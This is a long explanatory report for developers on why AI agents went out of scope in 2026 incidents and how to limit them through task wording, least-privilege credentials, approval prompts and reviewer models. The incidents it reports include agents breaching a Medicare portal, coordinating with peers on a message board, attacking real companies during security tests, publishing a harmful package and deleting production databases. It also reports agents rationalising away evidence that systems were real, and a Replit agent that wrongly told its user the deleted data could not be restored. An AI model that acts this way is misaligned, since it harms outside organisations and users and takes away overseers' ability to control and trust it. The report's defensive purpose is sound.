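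The 6 March case began with a request for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The agent first asked for the data directly, then went through an outside service, and finally wrote its own program, according to the Transluce report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). In May and June, agents went further and tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Each attempt consisted of a few probes, and the researchers found no evidence that any of them worked. OpenAI confirmed all three attempts, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot also quotes.

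The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal succeeded. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards of the company's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out the agent's instructions without an account or password. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

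In September some researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent might simply have followed the code to that address. Documents released later resolve much of this doubt. An open address could explain how the agent reached the server, but not why it ran instructions and wrote a file there, and the agency that runs the portal confirmed that the flaw existed. As of late September, neither side had released the agent's logs, so the account of what it read depends on OpenAI's review.

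### What the public traces can establish

Much of the remaining evidence consists of requests that outsiders found in archives and scanning services. These records can show that somebody sent a request, but they are weaker evidence of who ran the agent, what its instructions were, and whether it obtained anything without leaving a trace.

In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, Rowan H-J (2026) makes one of the more careful attributions, calling it "highly likely" that OpenAI's agents scanned a statistics service run by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The agents made about 16,500 scans between 13 April and 19 June, partly by guessing the names of the service's data fields. Forty minutes after one scan, somebody created a wiki page listing the exact addresses that the scans had used. Of the 54 internet addresses behind that page and related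 activity, 45 had also edited a wiki during the message campaign that OpenAI has acknowledged. Some of the agents' own labels contained "ChatGPT". The attribution seems fair, though OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki campaign does not cover every scan.

For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining the public data for the company Asymmetric Security. They found that agents had reached staging systems, where organisations test changes before publishing them. Some of these systems returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. Agents had also searched for exposed configuration files, but the investigators found no sign that they had succeeded. Because the agents' methods left some records erased or inaccessible, the investigators could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

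A second Transluce report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes two crude hacking attempts that failed, one on a US Department of Education database and one on Library and Archives Canada. Agents also probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states, sometimes in breach of the sites' usage policies. The researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information. Much of this is closer to inconsiderate use of a website than to breaking into it. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (Reuters, 2026) reports similar conduct by OpenAI's agents, which used more than ten further websites for unauthorised messages without hacking them.

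None of these traces contain the agents' reasoning. Researchers infer from the pages an agent requested that it was collecting statistics, which is a reasonable guess. The group that pieced together the wiki messages acknowledged that it didn't have the agents' reasoning either, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

The problem does not appear to be confined to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's finding that models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok tried to get past a US environmental agency's registration and bot checks during benchmark runs, though it has not been established that any succeeded. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) followed a large group of agents on Tencent's cloud platform that were answering everyday questions about places in China. The agents worked around a map service's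 protections and used credentials they had found exposed on other sites, but most attempts failed. Eicher and colleagues found no evidence that these agents collaborated, so agents can evidently start behaving this way without a message board.

| Date in 2026 | Target | What agents did | How firm the evidence is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April–19 June | UNCTAD statistics service | About 16,500 scans, some guessing at data fields | Public traces; OpenAI's agents "highly likely" | Rowan H-J |
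| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico | Attempted hack | OpenAI confirmed it; no sign of success | Cable and colleagues; Slashdot |
| 28 May | Data USA | Attempted hack | OpenAI confirmed it; no sign of success | Cable and colleagues; Slashdot |
| 17 June | US Department of Education | Attempted hack | Public traces; no sign of success | Majid and colleagues; Cable and colleagues |
| 19 June, Australian time | Medicare statistics portal | Ran instructions on the server and read internal files | OpenAI and the agency confirmed it | Information Age |
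| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Attempted hack | OpenAI confirmed it; no sign of success | Cable and colleagues; Slashdot |
| 28 September–8 October | Chinese map service Amap | Worked around protections, used exposed credentials | Public traces; agents ran on Tencent's cloud | Eicher and colleagues |

### How often it happens, and how to test for it

The measured rates vary widely. AISI's 10 out-of-scope runs in 122 are about 8%, and Anthropic's 6 in 141,006 are about one in 23,500. In July, about 1,200 of the agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, which is at most 6% if the "tens of thousands" launched were at least 20,000. But among the agents that had spent several hours on the board, more than 90% went on to attack another company. An average over all runs would hide that difference, so a developer needs to know how the model behaves once it meets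 an obstacle and sees a way around it.

A developer can test how readily an agent goes past its instructions by giving it tasks that resemble its real work but have no permitted solution, and by placing a tempting but prohibited shortcut nearby, such as a stray credential that leads only to a decoy. The tests should run in a closed environment. Failed attempts to use the shortcut should count as well as successful ones, because a later model may be skilful enough to succeed. The developer can also record how often the agent stops and says that the task can't be done.

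The number of runs needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. At AISI's rate, about 35 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. At Anthropic's rate, it would take about 70,000. If a test produces no violations, a standard rule of thumb is that the true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of runs. After 300 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean ten violations a day for a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day. Few developers can do enough runs to rule out a rare failure, but a few dozen runs on well-chosen impossible tasks will expose a model that fails often.

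The test should use the finished agent, not the bare model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with the harness and standing instructions of its coding product could reduce their tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than a hundredth of its usual level in research tests. A developer who writes a different harness can't assume the same benefit. A test also can't settle how an agent will behave when it believes the stakes are real. Some of Anthropic's models attacked real companies because they thought the companies were part of an exercise, and a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would at work.

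### Failures of containment or of the model's aims

People who have studied these incidents disagree about what failed. Some blame the operators for leaving a way out of the sandbox. Others think the fault lies in the model's dispositions, which a better sandbox would not change.

Nearly all of the July agents were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set, so Alan Woodward, who rejected the word "rogue", was right about their goal. But they disregarded the limits that came with it. OpenAI had told them to attack only through the specified weakness, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face lay outside their task.

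Anthropic's conclusion that no model was pursuing a goal of its own fits its three cases, but it does not explain what failed. The operator's errors put the agents within reach of real companies, and in four runs the model failed to stop after recognising that its target was real.

OpenAI accepts both explanations. It has strengthened its network controls, and it also calls the agents' conduct "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers happened to coincide. The July attack was exceptional in scale, but the conditions behind it are not unusual. The underlying behaviour is also hard to regard as an outlier, because in the data-gathering cases it appeared over several months, on dull tasks, against many different sites.

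Ajeya Cotra and her fellow investigators provide the best evidence that the models' dispositions matter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents freely gave away useful discoveries, and that some knowingly sacrificed their own chance of passing to produce information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this, so "trying to solve the test" can't be the full explanation. The investigators describe a general inclination to help peers. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and the habit may have spread to settings where nobody wanted it, so the inclination does not imply a secret plan. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

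A closed network would have stopped the July attack whatever the agents tried to do, which is the best argument for treating these incidents as failures of containment. The argument is much weaker for an agent that collects public data, because it needs the web to do its job and the sites it might attack are often ones it has permission to read. The Medicare portal, for example, was a public website. A developer can therefore tolerate a model that goes past its instructions more readily if the agent can work offline than if it has to browse the web.

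## Writing the task and its limits

After choosing a model, a developer has to write its task. The instructions need to specify which systems the agent may work on and rule out all others. They also need to describe the agent's surroundings accurately, including whether the systems it can reach are real. Finally, they need to cover what the agent should do if it can't finish and whom it should ask if it is unsure. Developers can easily leave this information out because a human contractor would supply much of it from common sense.

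In the capture-the-flag tests that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, the prompt set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. It also wrongly described the tests as a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

### The break-ins

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. The company's name matched the domain name of a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but it missed this one, which was not widely known. In four runs, Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from the practice system, came across the real company online and broke into its systems. It took credentials and reached a database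 with several hundred rows of data from the live service. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions on the practice system before it broke into the real one. It then downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account.

Irregular reports that the instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses, while Anthropic reports that no prompt stated which systems were in scope. They can both be right, because instructions can identify a target without forbidding the agent to touch other systems.

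Claude Mythos 5, working on a different exercise, decided to publish a harmful software package that it expected the fictional company to install. Doing so took more than 1,300 actions, most of them part of trying to open an account with PyPI, the public registry for Python software. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number so it could register an email address. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the live database of that vendor, a company it had not known existed when it published the package.

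The third model, an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its assigned target until the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then scanned about 9,000 targets for a replacement and broke into one company's internet-facing application. Later it recognised the name of a real company, labelled the system out of scope and stopped.

In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dates from January and brings the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task with a command provided for this, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information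 there.

Other companies' models also went wrong in Irregular's tests. OpenAI reports that the testers had given its model the same false statement before it attacked a real website. Semafor names Meta as another affected company, and Willison (2026) cites a report that Gemini's three break-ins, which Google confirmed in September, happened in an Irregular test in May. Since models from four developers went wrong in one firm's tests, the set-up must be a large part of the cause. But the set-up seldom led to an attack by itself. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. In three of the four Claude incidents, the model had already lost its target or failed to get the flag from it.

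### How the models explained away the evidence

All of these models eventually saw signs that they were on the real internet. Opus 4.7 accepted them, writing that it had found a real website with real users. It still assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site and the name matched.

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and it treated the date on the machines, 2026, as proof of staging. When security scanners began to install its package, it assumed they were a scripted part of the exercise.

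The research model checked most carefully whether the internet was real. It ran a series of tests and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed that the machines near its old target were other competitors' targets. It gave up the replica theory only when it recognised the real company.

In its July account, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped without prompting. This is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but Anthropic warned that these were isolated incidents and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The models had different tasks and saw different evidence.

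Later experiments justified the warning. Anthropic replayed the research model's run many times from the moment the model recognised the company, allowing up to ten further actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. The original stop may therefore have been lucky, although a model with more chances to stop might eventually do so. According to the report Willison cites, Google says Gemini also ended each of its intrusions after determining that the systems belonged to a real company. Stopping was right, but three stops are too few to establish how reliably Gemini would stop again.

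Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had acted on a false statement. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

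The best evidence of bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. This gap somewhat overstates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly about a question that the original model had often ignored. But the original model had described the results as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions, so inattention can't explain most of the difference. For the research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

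It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 recognized that its actions could be harmful. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when promised that operators would not read the reply, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that try to translate the model's internal activity into words also gave some hints of doubt missing from its answers, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive because the tools can produce false details.

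Some of the bias may come from training. Models practise largely in simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this makes them lean towards assuming a simulation when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website was a mock-up. It was right, but the habit becomes dangerous when the model mistakes a real website for a mock-up. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. It released a version trained without these exercises, partly because its staff found that version much more usable, and now calls dropping them a mistake. Anthropic also penalised the released version for asking unnecessary questions during training, so an operator who wants an agent to ask before acting should say so explicitly.

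The July interpretation still partly holds. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website does not prove to a model that it has left the exercise. The false statement led the models to assume they were in an exercise, and biased reasoning led them to keep that assumption after the evidence pointed the other way. An operator can make the assumption irrelevant by writing limits that apply whether or not the environment is real.

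### Wording that changed what the models did

Anthropic tested several such limits by editing the incident transcripts. It cut a transcript at a chosen point, added or changed some text, and had the model continue from there many times. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses. All the replays start from runs that were already going wrong, so their percentages don't predict how often an agent starting a new task would misbehave. The replays are better at showing which changes in wording affect the model's behavior.

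Telling Opus 4.7 that access was not permitted changed its behavior far more than giving it evidence that the company was real. With the transcript unchanged, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. The rate was 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. It fell to 23% when Anthropic added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

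Mythos 5 also carried on when it had reason to think its target was real. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So telling an agent that "some of these systems may be real" is of little use. The agent needs a list of the systems it may touch and a prohibition on touching any others.

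The research model benefited from being allowed to stop. Anthropic told it that if a failure in the environment made the task impossible, it could end the task with a particular command, without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. When replayed from the point where its target had gone down, the model used the command within four turns every time. When replayed from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The offer evidently works best before the agent has begun looking for another target. The Opus 4.6 incident shows that somebody also has to check that the command works.

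Anthropic has since turned some of these lessons into rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) requires every prompt to set out the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Testers must write the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the operator is wrong about the network, an agent that was told it has no internet access may explain the contradiction by concluding that the internet it sees is simulated. An instruction to stay offline remains valid however the network is set up. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because impossible tasks push agents to act outside the permitted scope.

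Irregular wants to recheck the names of fictional companies before each run, because people register new domains all the time and someone may have taken a name since the test's designers last checked. Domain names ending in .test or .example avoid this problem because internet standards reserve those endings and nobody can register them, but a model will probably recognise such a name as artificial.

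OpenAI's preliminary finding is that a product's harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task) can cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline. Wording may also explain part of this reduction. The system prompts in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, while the baseline used the shorter, generic prompts OpenAI gives research models.

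The improvement may not be due entirely to the wording, because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, and a harness can change an agent's behaviour through the tools it offers and the way it presents their results. OpenAI's report also attributes the finding to the ChatGPT harness and prompt in one passage and to those of Codex in another, so it isn't clear which product's instructions had this effect. The report doesn't give the baseline rate either. If violations had occurred in 50% of runs, cutting them to 1% of that rate would still leave five in every thousand runs. The result is still a good reason to write proper standing instructions.

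### Why a written rule is not enough

A rule is only part of the text that influences what a model does, and much of that text records the model's own recent actions. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with an inserted reminder that only the systems explicitly named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn followed the reminder and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this pattern a momentum effect and also saw it in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

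The Claude runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and some involved around 2,000 actions. By the end, a rule at the top of the prompt is far back in the record. Harnesses also shorten the record of a long run by replacing older parts with a summary, which might omit the rule. A developer can have the harness repeat the limits just before any action that reaches a new system or publishes something. The replay results support this, although the model continued in one replay in ten even when the reminder came immediately before. Anthropic tested single reminders, so it is unknown whether a model would start to ignore frequent ones.

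Some agents also understand a rule and break it, as many of OpenAI's July agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Some of AISI's agents also went out of scope, although the prompt named both permitted and forbidden systems. AISI explains that it had not been clear before that models with alignment training also needed instructions for using the internet.

Anthropic has since built simulated exercises that can only be solved by going outside the stated scope. In 82% of runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a harmful package or breaking into an outsider's system. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. Even so, the written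 scope did not stop the best of the three from acting harmfully in almost a third of runs.

The operator can make mistakes too, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until the review in July. The list of targets in the prompt therefore needs a matching list that the network enforces.

### A vague task, rewritten

Suppose a company wants an agent to test a practice copy of a staff portal. It has set up two machines on an internal network and hidden a flag on one of them. Someone writes this task:

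"Get into the Larkfield staff portal and bring back the flag. This is a simulation with no internet access. Do whatever it takes."

Larkfield is an invented company, but a real business could easily have the same name. The table breaks the task into parts, gives a replacement for each, and adds two subjects that the original leaves out.

| Vague task | Rewritten line | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
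| "Get into the Larkfield staff portal" | "Your only targets are the machines at 10.20.0.11 and 10.20.0.12. Any other system with the Larkfield name is not a target." | Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched. |
| Nothing about other systems | "Do not access any other system, including neighbouring machines and public websites. Being able to reach a system does not mean you may use it." | The research model took its target's neighbours for part of the exercise. |
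| "Do whatever it takes" | "On the targets, you may scan, log in and read files. Do not change or delete data, open accounts, publish anything or contact anyone." | Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account, and Mythos 5 published harmful software. |
| "This is a simulation with no internet access" | "The two targets are practice machines. Treat everything else as real. Do not use the internet. If you find a connection, stop and report it." | The models used a false statement to explain away evidence that they were online. |
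| "Bring back the flag" | "Submit the flag only if you got it from these targets. If a target stops responding or you run out of permitted methods, use the stop command and give your reason. A documented failure is an acceptable result." | The research model went looking for a new target when its own shut down. |
| Nobody to ask | "If you are unsure whether something is allowed, ask the duty engineer with the question tool, and leave it alone until a person answers. No answer means no. Other agents cannot give permission." | Opus 4.7 hardly considered who had authorised its attack, and one of OpenAI's July agents took another agent's "GO" as approval. |

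The operator has to make sure that what the rewritten task says is true throughout the run. Before the run, someone should confirm that both machines answer at those addresses and that an agent can reach the flag by permitted means. They should also try to open an outside connection from the agent's machine, use the stop command once, and make sure that a person is reading the questions. If the practice machines shut down after 24 hours, the run should end before then.

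Nobody has tested these lines together. The prohibition on other systems and the offer of a way out have the best support, because Anthropic's replays tested similar wording directly. The line about asking a person has weaker support. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 in replays whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that it did not. The model could evidently reach the right answer when asked these follow-up questions, but a model that treats its permission as settled may never use the question tool.

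Tighter instructions have drawbacks. Irregular argues that some security tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it may miss what attackers could do with the model. An operator who needs this access can replace the ban with a short list of permitted sites and uses. Letting an agent report that a task is impossible also has a drawback, because the agent may give up too soon. Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos 5 called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible after all. Poor excuses are easier to catch if the agent must give a reason and someone reads it.

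The same approach works for the ordinary job of fixing a failing build. "Get the build passing" becomes an instruction to change only the files in one project, download libraries only from the company's registry, and leave alone any credential the task does not name. If a library or password is missing, the agent should report which one and stop. The instruction should also forbid deleting or weakening a test to make the build pass, since doing so would satisfy the original wording.

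## Granting accounts, credentials and permissions

An instruction to leave a credential alone works only if the agent follows it, whereas a permission works even if the agent doesn't, because the service refuses the request. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested written rules and an enforced gate on four coding agents. With a neutral rules file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Where the gate was active, it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps and no agent got past it. The numbers are small, and the study's preset analysis returned no verdict. But in one run, the gate refused an agent seven times as it tried to purge a calendar, and the agent reported that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator token from an old backup file.

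Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as it needs it. The rule is much older than AI agents, and OpenAI still lists it among the security fundamentals in its report on the July attack.

### Least privilege, step by step

An agent needs its own account on every service it uses. If it runs under the developer's account, it can do everything the developer can, and nobody can tell from the service's logs which of the two acted. With a separate account, the agent can have fewer rights than the person who started it, and the operator can shut it out without locking out the person. If several agents work at once, each needs its own account.

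The credential for that account should cover one job and then expire. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the tokens offered by Railway, a company that hosts websites and databases. The broadest token gives access to everything in a customer's account, and the narrowest can be limited to a single environment, such as the practice copy of one project. Railway also lets an agent's tools log in through the browser, which gives them a short-lived token for chosen projects and leaves nothing on disk. Expiry mainly protects against forgotten tokens and does little to stop an agent that holds a valid one, because a deletion takes seconds.

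Permission to read should be separate from permission to write. OpenAI's agents needed write access to upload their malicious dataset to Hugging Face, so read-only tokens would have forced them to find another way. Read access can also do harm. The coding assistant that Udinmwen describes leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. Developers should therefore keep passwords out of files that an agent reads for other reasons. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping the company's coding agent's login credentials in the operating system's protected store.

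Finally, an agent should not be able to use a low-privilege account to gain administrative access. It should not be able to grant roles, create accounts or change its own permissions. A route that is harder to spot is the automated build system, which often holds stronger credentials than the people who submit code to it. One of OpenAI's agents opened a draft change to a private Hugging Face repository. Nobody merged the change, but opening it was enough to make the company's build system run the agent's code. Another of the July agents stole a temporary credential for one Hugging Face machine. Because the credential had narrow permissions, the agent could read information about that machine, but the service rejected its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

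### What a shared credential cost OpenAI

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one credential for the package server, which broke several of these rules. OpenAI describes it in its timeline as a reader credential, but agents used it to leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. Developers should test what a supposedly read-only credential can do before giving it to agents.

On 26 June agents found a weakness in the server's system for renewing credentials and used it to gain administrator rights with the shared credential. Many sandboxes held that credential, so agents in any of them could have exploited the same weakness. If each agent had had its own credential, the operator could have revoked one agent's access without interrupting everyone else's work, although the flaw would have remained.

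A shared credential also makes activity harder to attribute, because every agent using it appears to the server as the same account. OpenAI lists poor attribution among the risks its controls were meant to address, though it does not say the shared credential delayed its investigation. Responders traced the scanning of 27 June to the ExploitGym run, but the login alone could not have shown which of the run's many agents was responsible.

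After OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, the rebuilt server still answered some requests that carried no credential. On 9 July agents used this to obtain tokens valid for a year. They tried to use the tokens to gain administrator rights and failed, but later gained those rights through a different flaw. By 20 July responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The agents had also taken the key that the server used to sign credentials, so they could produce new administrator tokens without any of those accounts. After such a theft, the operator has to replace the key as well as delete the accounts.

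### Production data that agents deleted

Most developers are more likely to lose their own data than to have an agent attack another company. In the following cases, agents damaged production systems, the ones that real customers use, with credentials that worked as intended.

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted SaaStr's records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, had not realised that the development and live versions of its application shared one database. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent eleven times in capital letters to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but that he recovered it himself. Replit then separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

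In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's customers use to track their cloud spending failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China while Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was working. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs approval from two people to make changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than anyone expected. Amazon blames the misconfigured role and argues that any developer tool could have caused the same outage. According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". A narrower role would have prevented the outage, but if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent still chose to delete a live environment.

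*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how an AI agent destroyed DataTalks.Club, his site for data courses. On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a new website to the cloud set-up that ran his courses. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing saved $5–10 a month. He had also changed computers and left behind the file that records which cloud resources exist, so the agent created duplicates. During the clean-up, the agent loaded the old file, which described the live site, and proposed destroying everything listed in it. Grigorev thought the explanation was logical and did not stop the agent. The command deleted two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it after 24 hours.

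In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent was working on a test copy when it found an access token for Railway, the database's host, on the user's machine. It used the token, guessing that the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane, the company's founder, adds in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups were stored in the same volume as the data and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data.

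The token gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's set-up page did not make the narrower options obvious. Deletions made on the website could already be undone for 48 hours, but those made through Railway's API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to API deletions.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it, according to a Russian-language report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a later accident involving an agent that had access to a production server.

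| Date | Case | Permission that made the damage possible | Permission that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit and SaaStr | Write access to one database that served both development and live use | Write access to a separate development database only |
| December 2025 | Amazon's Kiro | The engineer's own role, which was too broad | A role for the agent that cannot delete production environments |
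| February 2026 | DataTalks.Club | Permission to run any infrastructure command on the live account | Permission to draft changes, which a person then runs |
| April 2026 | PocketOS | An account-wide token in a file the agent could read | A token for the practice environment only |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Unlimited rights over the production database | A login for the test database only |

The last column leaves out backups because they only limit the loss. Two of these companies found that the same command had also deleted their backups. Grigorev now keeps copies that his infrastructure tool does not manage. Every night, an automatic job also builds a new database from Amazon's regular backup and checks that the database answers a query.

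### Asking a person every time

Some agents need to do risky things, such as releasing a new version of a website, so someone or something has to approve them. The simplest method is to ask the user. Claude Code did this by default before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading them.

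Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Developers guarding their own data might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects, but the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

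Asking users to approve actions also takes a lot of their time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. With manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. At ten seconds each, answering would take two hours, and the agent would have to wait whenever the user was away.

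A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Users also pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Asking users a few questions about whole plans or irreversible steps is therefore likely to get better answers than asking hundreds about single commands.

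### Fixed rules

A fixed rule allows or blocks an action without asking anyone. OpenAI lets Codex view proposed code changes and inspect the state of its servers without approval, and administrators can impose settings that users cannot override. The check takes almost no time and gives the same result on every run, but developers have to write the rules and update them whenever the agent needs a new tool.

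A rule's miss rate depends on its breadth. Many programming languages can start any other program, so a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets an agent do nearly anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's Codex users had that rule. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written their own rules for shell commands, and many of these rules are just as broad.

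Fixed rules also can't account for an action's purpose. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may leak it. A rule can check the destination, but only if its author thought of that case. Rules suit actions that are always or never acceptable. The service that holds the data should enforce the prohibitions, because an agent can't use persuasion to get around a database that blocks deletions.

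### A second model as reviewer

OpenAI's auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode send risky actions to another model for review. In auto-review, actions inside Codex's sandbox run without review. For actions outside it, a separate agent considers the user's wishes, the security policy and the likely effects. In a sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewer approved all but seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped for the user's input after the other three, so it interrupted users three times instead of 720.

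Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help. OpenAI also ran it on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it into approving some commands. They also warn that it doesn't monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox, so an agent may be able to read a production password stored there without Auto-review detecting it.

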